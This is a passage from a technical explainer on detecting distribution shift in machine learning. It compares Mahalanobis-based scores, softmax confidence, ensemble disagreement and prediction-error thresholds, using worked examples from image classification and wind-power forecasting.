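Mahalanobis distance can only detect differences that the features preserve. Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but when they used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 53.7%. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues described label blindness as a problem in training without labels, but training with labels causes a similar loss when a difference does not help to separate the training classes.

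The result also varies between networks trained on the same classes. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace much of this variation to the lengths of the feature vectors. They examined networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, including SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 features. The lengths varied widely, both within classes and between them. If the features of a class were Gaussian, nearly all its vectors would have about the same length, because random variation averages out over so many features. The amount of variation also differed from class to class, so one shared covariance matrix fitted many classes badly.

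Images with short feature vectors got low Mahalanobis scores whether they were familiar or novel. This explains why the method sometimes fails to detect plain black or single-colour images. These images cause little activity in the network, so their feature vectors are short and the method treats them as familiar.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, then computes the class means and covariance matrix from the normalised vectors. As a result, only the direction of a vector affects its score. For example, (3, 4), which has length 5, and (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, both become (0.6, 0.8) and get the same score.

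Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on five sets of novel images. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of novel images that also passed, called FPR95 because these images count as false positives. On average, softmax confidence missed 52.7% of novel images, plain Mahalanobis distance 42.5% and Mahalanobis++ 34.9%. They also tested three of the networks on 17 kinds of artificial image, such as noise, and counted a method as failing on a kind if it missed at least 10% of the images. The plain distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds on the three networks respectively, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

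Normalising made detection worse for three of the 44 networks. Two of these were vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, and their feature lengths already behaved much as the Gaussian model predicts. For the larger of the two, the share of missed images rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. This fits Müller and Hein's explanation, since normalisation had little to correct in these two networks.

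### Recent results

In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) compare these scores with several others, including one they introduce. The table shows AUROCs averaged over six sets of novel images for the CIFAR datasets and five for ImageNet. ResNets are convolutional networks, and Swin-B and ViT-B are transformers.

| Training data | Network | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
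| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 88.1% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.7% | 66.9% | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 66.5% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet | Swin-B | 79.6% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 81.0% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 88.2% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance is far worse than softmax confidence on two of these networks and clearly better on two others. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, it reached 77.0% on pictures of textures but only 56.5% on CIFAR-10. When Kim and Yoon used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to detect house numbers, softmax confidence reached 90.5% and the plain distance 89.2%, the reverse of the order in Lee and colleagues' original comparison. Mahalanobis++ beats softmax confidence in every row, although by less than one point on CIFAR-10.

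MahaVar adds a second signal to Mahalanobis++. A familiar image is usually close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances to the various classes differ a lot. A novel image is more often moderately far from every class. Suppose the squared distances to three classes are 1, 16 and 18 for a familiar image and 9, 11 and 12 for a novel one. Their variances are about 58 and 1.6. With detection scores that rise with novelty, MahaVar is

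smallest squared distance − α × variance of the squared distances

where α is a small positive number.

Kim and Yoon explain this by neural collapse, in which, late in training, the features of each class shrink towards their mean and the class means become equally far apart, at distance K. In the ideal case, the squared distance from a familiar image is 0 for its own class and K² for each of the other C − 1 classes, so the variance across classes is (C − 1)K⁴/C². All C means can be equally far apart only if there are at least C − 1 features. ViT-B has only 768 features for 1,000 classes, and the variance term added 0.3 points on it, compared with 1.2 on the other two ImageNet networks.

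The improvement is small. Kim and Yoon chose α using novel images from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR experiments and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. The tests include other images from the same two collections, so the chosen α may work better on them than on images from an unknown source. On CIFAR-10, the variance term lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 90.2% to 85.2%.

When they replaced the Mahalanobis distance in Mahalanobis++ with straight-line distance, the ImageNet average was 87.4%, compared with 87.8% for Mahalanobis++ and 80.2% for plain Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix therefore contributes little once the vectors have the same length.

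All these tests concern semantic shift, so an AUROC of 88% says nothing about concept shift.

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that refining softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance cannot fix their basic flaw, which is that neither measures whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Low softmax confidence means that the model is unsure which known class to choose, and a large Mahalanobis distance means that the input's features are unusual. They look for cases where a score suggests a different distribution but the input comes from the training distribution, or the reverse.

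Softmax confidence can be low for in-distribution images and high for out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a computer and a cup, and could correctly have more than one label. Models are less confident about these images, although they come from the same distribution as the training data. Softmax confidence separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%. Models were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, so detection was close to chance.

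Such cases are common. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of novel ones on average, with a range of 44.8% to 83.2%.

The same problem appeared with text. A language model was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same kind of threshold, softmax confidence missed 95.6% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions, slightly more than the 95% a detector would miss by flagging a random 5% of pairs. However, the caption pairs have the same three possible labels, so this is probably a covariate shift that the model can often handle, and missing it may do little harm.

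For Mahalanobis distance, Li and colleagues separate two sources of error. The first is overlap between the features of familiar and novel images, as with the cats and dogs. To measure it, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image. A real detector could not be trained this way because the novel images are not available in advance. Even with the largest network they tried, this classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below 100%. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot.

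The second source is irrelevant features. Only some directions in the feature space separate familiar images from a given set of novel ones, and variation in the others obscures the difference. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 directions that worked best for each novel dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs, so choosing directions in advance requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

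They also gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. This made the Gaussian model fit familiar images less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. A better fit to the familiar data therefore doesn't always improve detection, which casts some doubt on Müller and Hein's explanation that normalisation works because it improves the Gaussian fit. Kim and Yoon's finding that the covariance matrix hardly matters after normalisation also suggests that the fit is only part of the reason.

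### How far the objection reaches

Li and colleagues show that these scores must fail on some inputs, but this doesn't establish how often they fail. A score can be useful if it tends to be higher for novel inputs, and most of the AUROCs above are well over 50%. A network trained only on cars and trucks is also an extreme case. Networks trained on more varied images learn more features, so a dog's features are less likely to resemble a truck's. Li and colleagues accept that such training generally helps, though it didn't eliminate the error even in their largest models.

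A second possible answer is to combine scores that fail on different inputs. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, studied 28 scores and found that several carry complementary information. One of their four ways of combining scores is a majority vote, which raises an alarm if at least half of the detectors do. They report that combinations significantly improved on the best existing results. Li and colleagues had less success adding softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance together. The sum helped some networks detect textures, but it had no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or ImageNet-OOD. The difference may come from the choice of scores, because Novello and colleagues select which ones to combine and found that many are redundant.

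Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance share some failures. The network computes its logits from the final-layer features, so if a dog and a cat have identical features, they also have identical logits. Each score is then the same for both animals, and so is any combination of the two scores. Earlier layers can help because they may still contain a difference that the last layer has discarded. Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier layers often gave better detection than the final ones.

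Another option is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of other things. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. This approach suits applications where the likely kinds of novelty are known, which is not the case for self-driving cars.

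### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Users often want to detect wrong predictions on both familiar and unusual inputs, and softmax confidence has an advantage for this task. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to separate correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images, with an AUROC of 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100.

The two-feature example shows why Mahalanobis distance is less suited to detecting the classifier's likely errors. At (4, 0), halfway between cats and dogs, the classifier is wrong half the time, but the distance is below the threshold. At (0, 3), the distance is above the threshold, but if the example's Gaussian model is right, the classifier is almost certain to be correct.

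The experiments with medical artefacts showed the same trade-off. Scores based on features, such as Mahalanobis distance, were typically better than scores based on the model's output at detecting images with rulers or annotations, but typically worse at separating correct from incorrect diagnoses, with or without artefacts in the images. The researchers therefore recommended using both kinds of score. A clinic could use the feature-based score to find images that need a retake and softmax confidence to find diagnoses that need a second opinion.

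### The four cases of shift

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. A new camera changes P(X). If doctors later adopt stricter criteria for one diagnosis, P(Y|X) changes.

| Case | Example | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | Old camera, old criteria | False alarms, mostly on ambiguous lesions | False alarms, mostly on lesions with rare features |
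| Covariate shift | New camera, old criteria | Detects it if the new photographs make the classifier less sure | Detects it if the features move away from every class mean |
| Concept shift | Old camera, new criteria | Misses it: AUROC 50% | Misses it: AUROC 50% |
| Combined shift | New camera, new criteria | Same alarms as for the new camera alone | Same alarms as for the new camera alone |

When P(X) changes, whether or not P(Y|X) also changes, which score is better depends on the direction in which the inputs move. In the two-feature example, only the softmax score detects a shift from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and only the Mahalanobis score detects a shift from (0, 0) to (0, 3). If the inputs move from (3, 0) to (0, 0), both scores fall, so the new inputs look more familiar than the old ones.

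Good training can also make a covariate shift harder to detect. Developers often train a classifier on images of varying brightness so that its predictions stay the same when the brightness changes. The better this works, the less a change in brightness affects the features or the logits. Li and colleagues point out that using those predictions to detect covariate shift conflicts with this aim. Missing a shift that the classifier handles well may be acceptable, but it means that the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that P(X) has stayed the same.

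The wind turbine forecast is a number, so there are no class probabilities from which to compute softmax confidence. Mahalanobis distance still works, with one mean for all the weather data instead of one per class. Suppose temperatures in the training year averaged 10 °C with a standard deviation of 7 °C and were unrelated to the other inputs. A temperature of −15 °C is then 3.6 standard deviations from the mean and adds 12.8 to the squared distance, whatever the state of the turbine.

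## What does epistemic uncertainty reveal about a new input?

High epistemic uncertainty at an input indicates that the training data did not determine what the model should predict there. A single network's softmax confidence does not measure this uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may have too little data to be sure of her estimate of 20%.

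The networks in a deep ensemble learn from the same data, but each starts from different random weights and usually sees the examples in a different random order. Where the trained networks disagree, the prediction depends partly on these random differences. A different training set from the same source would also have changed the networks, but an ensemble with one shared training set doesn't measure that variation. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), the randomness of training appears to cause more variation than the choice of training set.

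### Disagreement between forecasts

In regression, network m predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². To combine M such forecasts, imagine choosing a network at random and drawing the label y from its forecast. For network m, the average of y² is σ_m² + μ_m². Averaging this over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ gives the variance of the combined forecast:

total variance = average of σ_m² + (average of μ_m² − μ̄²)

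The formula splits the total into two parts. The average predicted variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the part in brackets, which is the variance of the predicted means, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose four networks predict means of 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 2.5 and the average squared mean is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/4 = 7.5, so the variance of the means, which is the epistemic part, is 7.5 − 6.25 = 1.25. The total variance is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25. If all four networks predicted a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2.25, the total would be the same, but none of it would be epistemic.

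For the wind turbine, suppose each of the five networks predicts a standard deviation of 20 kW on both days:

| Day at 8 m/s | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | Total variance | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 400 | 4 | 404 | 20 kW |
| −15 °C | 400 | 2,600 | 3,000 | 55 kW |

Disagreement accounts for 1% of the total variance on the ordinary day and 87% on the cold one. (ODDS, the combined score of Xu, Ganesh and Pasula, contains a ratio of variances.)

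### Disagreement between classifiers

Classifiers output probabilities, so the usual measure of their uncertainty is entropy:

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C)

This is 0 if one class has probability 1, and reaches its maximum of log C if all C classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If p̄ is the average of the networks' probabilities, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + mutual information

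H(p̄) is the predictive entropy and measures total uncertainty. The average of H(p_m) is the expected entropy and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty, and equals the average over the networks of

Σ_k p_mk log(p_mk / p̄_k)

where p_mk is the probability that network m gives to class k. It is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. Here are three cases with two networks and the classes cat and dog:

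| Network 1 (cat, dog) | Network 2 (cat, dog) | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The averaged softmax confidence is 50% in the first two rows, but only the second involves disagreement. In principle, mutual information therefore avoids the false alarms that softmax confidence raises on familiar but ambiguous images. Mutual information is zero in the last row, even if the picture shows a truck.

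In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) argue that a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should, among other properties, depend on how far the predictions spread and not on where they lie. Mutual information lacks this property. If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the mutual information is 0.020 nats, but if they give 0.01 and 0.21, which are equally far apart, it is 0.062 nats. Sale and colleagues propose measures based on variance, which give both pairs the same value.

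Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, used five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to detect the SVHN house numbers. Mutual information and a measure based on squared differences performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 87.2% and 86.8%. A third measure, which is zero whenever all the networks favour the same class, reached only 77.6%.

### When disagreement grows, and when it does not

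Training pulls the networks towards the same predictions wherever there are enough examples. Far from the examples, small differences between their predictions can grow. Suppose three networks have learned straight lines through the origin with slopes of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. At x = 1 their predictions span 0.2, and at x = 10 they span 2. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows a similar effect with a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range its predictions are wrong, but its predicted standard deviation grows.

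However, disagreement may not grow. If all five turbine networks ignore temperature, they all forecast about 800 kW at −15 °C and their disagreement stays near 2 kW. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) note more generally that a model too simple for its task can be wrong and still show little epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, if every image classifier in an ensemble relies on the same few features, they may all make the same confident mistake, such as taking dogs for trucks, as the car-and-truck classifier did.

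More training data can also make epistemic uncertainty a weaker signal of novelty. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited data a model's parameters become certain, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though novel inputs still exist. To demonstrate this, they trained a final layer on features from an existing network to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty in that layer's weights. As the training set grew, detection got worse, approaching the performance of a model with fixed weights. This argument is most convincing for models with few adjustable parameters, such as a single linear layer, where data from one region determine the predictions everywhere. A large network can fit the same training set with many different functions, which may still disagree outside the support of the training data. However, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement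 in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work in which epistemic uncertainty vanishes as networks grow.

An experiment with wine shows that the result depends on how the new inputs differ. Wizgall and colleagues trained 17 methods on data about white wines and tested whether their epistemic uncertainty separated red wines from other white ones. They then repeated the test on red and white wines matched for their Mahalanobis distance from the training data. The matched red wines still had unusual combinations of features. These are some of the AUROCs:

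| Detector | All wines | Matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96.8% | 66.6% |
| SNGP-Het (network with a Gaussian-process output layer) | 97.6% | 54.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.2% | 53.7% |
| Classifier trained on both red and white wines | 99.7% | 95.4% |

On all wines, the ensemble was slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which takes much less computation. On the matched wines it was the best of the 17 methods, so disagreement among its members contains information that distance lacks. It was still far below the classifier's 95.4%. A real detector could not match that score because it would have no red wines to train on.

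### The ceiling on mutual information

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, derive bounds on entropy which imply that the mutual information of an ensemble of M networks is at most log M, or 1.61 nats for five networks. Mutual information is the average of log(p_mk/p̄_k), where p_mk is the probability network m gives to class k and p̄_k is the mean of that probability across the networks. Network m contributes p_mk/M to the mean, so p̄_k is at least p_mk/M. The ratio p_mk/p̄_k is therefore at most M, and the average of its logarithm is at most log M.

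Aldomà and colleagues argue that the epistemic signal saturates as a result, so inputs with very different degrees of novelty may get similar scores. But an ensemble reaches the ceiling only if its networks disagree completely, for example if each of the five assigns all its probability to a different class. Any sensible threshold would flag such an input. The ceiling therefore makes it hard to rank extremely novel inputs, but it doesn't explain why a detector would miss them. The paper also describes a more serious problem, which is that all the networks may extrapolate confidently to the same wrong class. Their mutual information is then close to zero, however high the ceiling is.

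The bound applies to entropy and does not limit the variance of the means in regression. If two networks forecast 800 − a and 800 + a kW, the variance of their means is a², which grows without limit as a increases.

### Mixed evidence on house numbers

Aldomà and colleagues also trained ensembles of five simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mix of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers from SVHN. The house numbers tended to have high predictive entropy, but many CIFAR-10 images had equally high entropy, and mutual information was not systematically higher for the house numbers. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, mutual information gave the worst results, while expected entropy and softmax confidence did better. The ensembles were even worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images with added noise, an example of covariate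 shift. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about labels is not enough and that a detector should model p(x,y).

Their networks classified only about 68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks this weak are likely to disagree about many familiar images too, which makes novel ones harder to pick out. Hofman and colleagues achieved an AUROC of 87.2% on the same pair of datasets with the same number of networks, which suggests that the failure is not inherent in mutual information. A more capable architecture probably explains part of the difference.

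In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 also showed more disagreement on novel images. Its average mutual information, which measures that disagreement, was 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones. This figure comes from a single run. It also compares only averages, so the values for the two groups may still overlap a good deal.

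It is less clear whether five networks are worth the extra computation. Kim and Yoon's ResNet-18 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 90.5% using softmax confidence alone. The comparison is rough because Hofman and colleagues trained their networks differently, but it doesn't suggest that mutual information is better for this task.

### Small training sets

Epistemic uncertainty should be most useful when training data are scarce, because the data then rule out fewer models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested this with training sets of at most 5,000 images. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for its weights instead of a single value for each. Raina and Schmah drew 500 sets of weights from this distribution and compared the resulting predictions, much as one would with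 an ensemble. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four sets of novel images for each kind of training data. The first column of results is for an ordinary network and the other two are for the Bayesian one.

| Training images | Softmax entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 handwritten digits | 46.8% | 85.8% | 86.7% |
| 1,000 handwritten digits | 73.3% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
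| 5,000 handwritten digits | 79.4% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 91.2% | 68.7% |

On digits, both Bayesian scores were much better than the ordinary network's softmax entropy, especially with only 500 training images. Some of this advantage may come from better classification, because the Bayesian network was 92.6% accurate with 500 images and the ordinary one 84.2%. With 5,000 images, the two networks' accuracies were within one point, but the Bayesian scores were still about 16 points ahead.

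On digits, the two Bayesian scores, predictive entropy and mutual information, detect novel images about equally well, even though predictive entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from averaging many predictions, and isolating the epistemic part adds little.

On CIFAR-10, isolating epistemic uncertainty made detection worse. Mutual information was more than 20 points worse than the ordinary network's softmax entropy, while predictive entropy was less than one point better. Both CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the Bayesian one also used those weights to set its prior. This may have kept its 500 sets of weights too similar for their predictions to differ much on novel images, though Raina and Schmah's results do not establish the cause.

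### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

The formulas above always split total uncertainty into two parts, but researchers disagree about whether the parts measure different things. Aldomà and colleagues found in an experiment that images with higher expected entropy also had higher mutual information on average. The researchers take this as evidence that mutual information does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

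Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, also point out that when a method does not account for a model's bias, it overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. For example, the turbine networks that do not take temperature as an input fit the extra power on cold days as random variation. They learn a larger noise variance and their predictions agree, although a model that included temperature would remove part of that variance.

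Some recent methods try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by design. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate parameters for each, training the epistemic part to predict reducible errors and the aleatoric part to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement between human annotators. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. *HybridFlow* (2025) also reports weaker correlations than standard training on regression data.

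The correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should not necessarily be zero, however, because noise in the labels makes the underlying relation harder to learn. Suppose a model estimates a turbine's average power in certain weather from 25 independent readings. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 kW, the standard error of the average is 20/√25 = 4 kW. If the noise doubles to 40 kW, the standard error doubles to 8 kW. Both uncertainties then rise together even though both are estimated perfectly.

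Wizgall and colleagues measured how strong this natural link is. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the labels from random functions with known noise, which let them calculate the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the variance among the functions that the data left plausible. The rank correlation between the true uncertainties was 0.42 on average, compared with 0.36 for a deep ensemble's estimates, so by this standard the ensemble did not mix them up too much. Some other methods did, including one based on decision trees, whose two estimates had a correlation of 1.00 and so ranked the inputs in essentially the same order.

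This weakens the case that correlated estimates must be faulty, but does not show that they are accurate. Across the methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 when the true value also included the model's own prediction error. Most methods captured the spread of plausible functions better than they captured this error, which agrees with Jiménez and colleagues' warning about bias.

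*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a measure derived from the decision at hand and the loss from getting it wrong. It also warns that mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and can be far off.

Better separation may not help much in detecting novel inputs. SNGP-Het was one of the two best methods at estimating the true epistemic uncertainty, and it tracked that uncertainty within the white-wine data far more closely than the ensembles did. But it performed close to chance at detecting the matched red wines, where the ensemble did best.

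### Changed labels at familiar inputs

After training, an ensemble's disagreement depends only on the input, so, like every input-only score, it has an AUROC of 50% under pure concept shift. The five turbine forecasts for a given day differ by the same amount whether the turbine is healthy or worn.

*JUCAL* (2026) explains that someone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at x, even if the labels there were noisy. A trained model can only have learned the P(Y|X) of its training period. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore suggests that the training data were sufficient to learn the old relation between inputs and labels, but it doesn't show whether that relation still holds.

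Even retraining on new labels may not make the change show up as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose half of the training records come from the healthy turbine and half from the aged one, in the same weather, and no input records the turbine's age. With enough data, every network learns a mean of 775 kW and a variance of 400 + 25² = 1,025, or a standard deviation of 32 kW. Because the networks agree, epistemic uncertainty is low and the wear looks like extra noise.

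Aldomà and colleagues swapped the labels of up to half of the cats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set. As they swapped more labels, accuracy fell and expected entropy rose, but mutual information stayed roughly constant.

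## What does a threshold on prediction error detect?

A threshold on prediction error detects labels that lie far from the model's prediction. Unlike ensemble disagreement or Mahalanobis distance, the error depends on the observed label, so it can respond to a pure concept shift. But the error can also be large because the label is noisy or the model predicts badly for an unfamiliar input.

### CLeaR: separate thresholds for weather and power

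CLeaR, the self-retraining system that He and Sick built for power forecasting, contains two networks. An autoencoder compresses seven weather features into four or five numbers and then tries to rebuild the original seven. A predictor uses the compressed numbers to forecast the wind farm's power. Each network has its own threshold, a "novelty buffer" of limited size and an unlimited "familiarity buffer". For each hour of data, the system works as follows:

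1. It compares the autoencoder's mean squared reconstruction error with the autoencoder's threshold. Samples above the threshold go into the novelty buffer and the rest into the familiarity buffer. He and Sick use a large reconstruction error as a sign that P(X) has changed.
2. Once the meters supply the actual power, it compares the predictor's squared error with the predictor's threshold and sorts the sample in the same way. He and Sick use a large error here as a sign that P(Y|X) has changed.
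3. When a novelty buffer is full, the system retrains that network on the buffer's contents. To limit forgetting, it penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data, a technique called online elastic weight consolidation (EWC).
4. It tests the retrained network on the familiarity buffer, sets a new threshold and empties both buffers.

The new threshold is α × MSE_min, where MSE_min is the average squared error after training and α is a fixed factor. In the wind experiment α was 0.75, so the threshold was below the average error. If forecast errors follow a bell curve of constant width, 39% of readings exceed such a threshold even when nothing has changed. At that rate, a buffer of 512 hourly samples fills up in about 55 days. CLeaR therefore keeps retraining whether or not there is a shift, and many of the samples in its novelty buffer are probably ordinary.

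In their first test, He and Sick used the autoencoder alone on an artificial series with daily and yearly cycles. It trained on 1,000 samples, updated itself during the next 10,000 and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. They ran each of 56 combinations of buffer size and α 20 times and compared the results with those of autoencoders trained on all 11,000 earlier samples at once. On the new samples, 32% of the runs beat the best of these autoencoders, but 41% did worse than the worst. The autoencoder was updated 10.2 times on average in the successful runs and 6.9 times in the unsuccessful ones. Smaller buffers allowed more updates but also caused more forgetting.

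The second experiment used the same split on hourly data from ten European wind farms. Power is a fraction of each farm's capacity, so the square root of the error gives a typical miss as a share of capacity:

| Predictor | Mean squared error on the last 1,000 hours | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first 1,000 hours only | 0.0412 | 20% |
| CLeaR with ordinary retraining | 0.0373 | 19% |
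| CLeaR with online EWC | 0.0218 | 15% |
| Trained on all 11,000 earlier hours at once | 0.0172 | 13% |

Updating with online EWC reduced the error on nine of the ten farms. Forgetting still occurred, with the error on the first 1,000 hours rising by 116% on average, compared with 355% under ordinary retraining.

These results show that updating helps, but not how well the thresholds detect shifts. He and Sick report no detection or false-alarm rates and do not compare CLeaR with retraining on a fixed schedule. The first 1,000 hours also cover only six weeks, so much of the improvement may come from training on data from the other seasons.

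### A large error does not show what changed

A large prediction error can occur because the label's true mean for a given input has changed, which is a concept shift. It can also occur under a pure covariate shift, when the input moves to a region where the forecast was never accurate.

In the earlier example of a turbine at −15 °C, the networks' average forecast is 47 kW too low for a healthy turbine but 3 kW too high for a worn one. An error threshold of 40 kW therefore flags the healthy turbine and misses the worn one.

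CLeaR's reconstruction error can help interpret the forecast error. If the autoencoder reconstructs the weather accurately but the power forecast is far off, unfamiliar weather is a less likely explanation. If both errors are large, the relation between weather and power may or may not have changed. CLeaR does not combine the two errors this way, because each one only triggers retraining of its own network. Retraining the autoencoder also changes the predictor's inputs, so it could increase the forecast error without any further shift in the data.

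He and Sick suggest using the model's uncertainty to detect changes when labels are unavailable. In ODDS, Xu and colleagues also use it when labels are available.

### When the noise depends on the input

A fixed threshold works badly if some labels are much noisier than others. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 at some inputs and 0.5 at others, and the detector flags any sample whose prediction is off by more than 3. At the noisier inputs, it falsely flags 13% of familiar samples. If the true mean then rises by 2 at the less noisy inputs, a change of four standard deviations, the detector catches only 2% of the samples there. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch 84% of them, but would raise the false alarm rate at the noisier inputs to 45%.

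Wind power has this problem because its noise depends on the weather. Below a turbine's rated output, power grows roughly with the cube of wind speed. If the forecast is 8 m/s and the actual wind speed is 9 m/s, a turbine expected to produce 800 kW produces about 1,140 kW. At 18 m/s, the same forecast error has almost no effect on output because the turbine is already at full power. A single threshold would therefore mark many ordinary hours of moderate wind as novel.

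One remedy is to divide the error by the standard deviation that the model predicts for that input. Another is to use the label likelihood. For a bell curve with predicted mean μ and variance σ², a low likelihood corresponds to a high value of

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

This is −2 times the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) adopts a variant of this formula in place of squared or absolute error because it takes the predicted variance into account. The table compares the three options when the true mean rises by 2 everywhere:

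| Alarm condition | False alarms, noisy inputs | False alarms, quiet inputs | Shift caught, noisy inputs | Shift caught, quiet inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 3 | 13% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Error above 2 standard deviations | 5% | 5% | 16% | 98% |
| Likelihood formula above 4 | 11% | 2% | 27% | 95% |

If half of the inputs are noisy, the fixed threshold and the likelihood have almost the same overall false-alarm rate, 6.7% and 6.3%, but the likelihood detects 61% of the shifted samples and the fixed threshold detects 17%. The likelihood still raises more false alarms at noisy inputs than at other inputs, because a wide bell curve is low even at its centre. Only the standardised error has the same false-alarm rate at all inputs.

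A simpler approach is to set a separate threshold for each known context. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) does this for the reconstruction errors of ship trajectories. Each threshold is the mean error in that context plus five standard deviations, which assumes the errors are roughly normal. But squared errors are often skewed. For a single number with Gaussian noise, the squared error exceeds such a threshold about 0.45% of the time, whereas the rate would be below one in a million if the squared error were itself normally distributed.

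All these corrections require a good estimate of the noise, and none accounts for the model's epistemic uncertainty. On the cold day, each turbine network predicts a standard deviation of 20 kW. The healthy turbine's error of 47 kW is 2.35 standard deviations, so it still sets off an alarm at a threshold of 2.

### Labels that are unusual for their inputs

Conditional anomaly detection looks for labels that are unusual given the input. *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Valko, 2011) gives the example of a drug whose dose increases with age. If a young patient receives a dose that is common among older patients, the combination is unusual even though neither the age nor the dose is unusual on its own.

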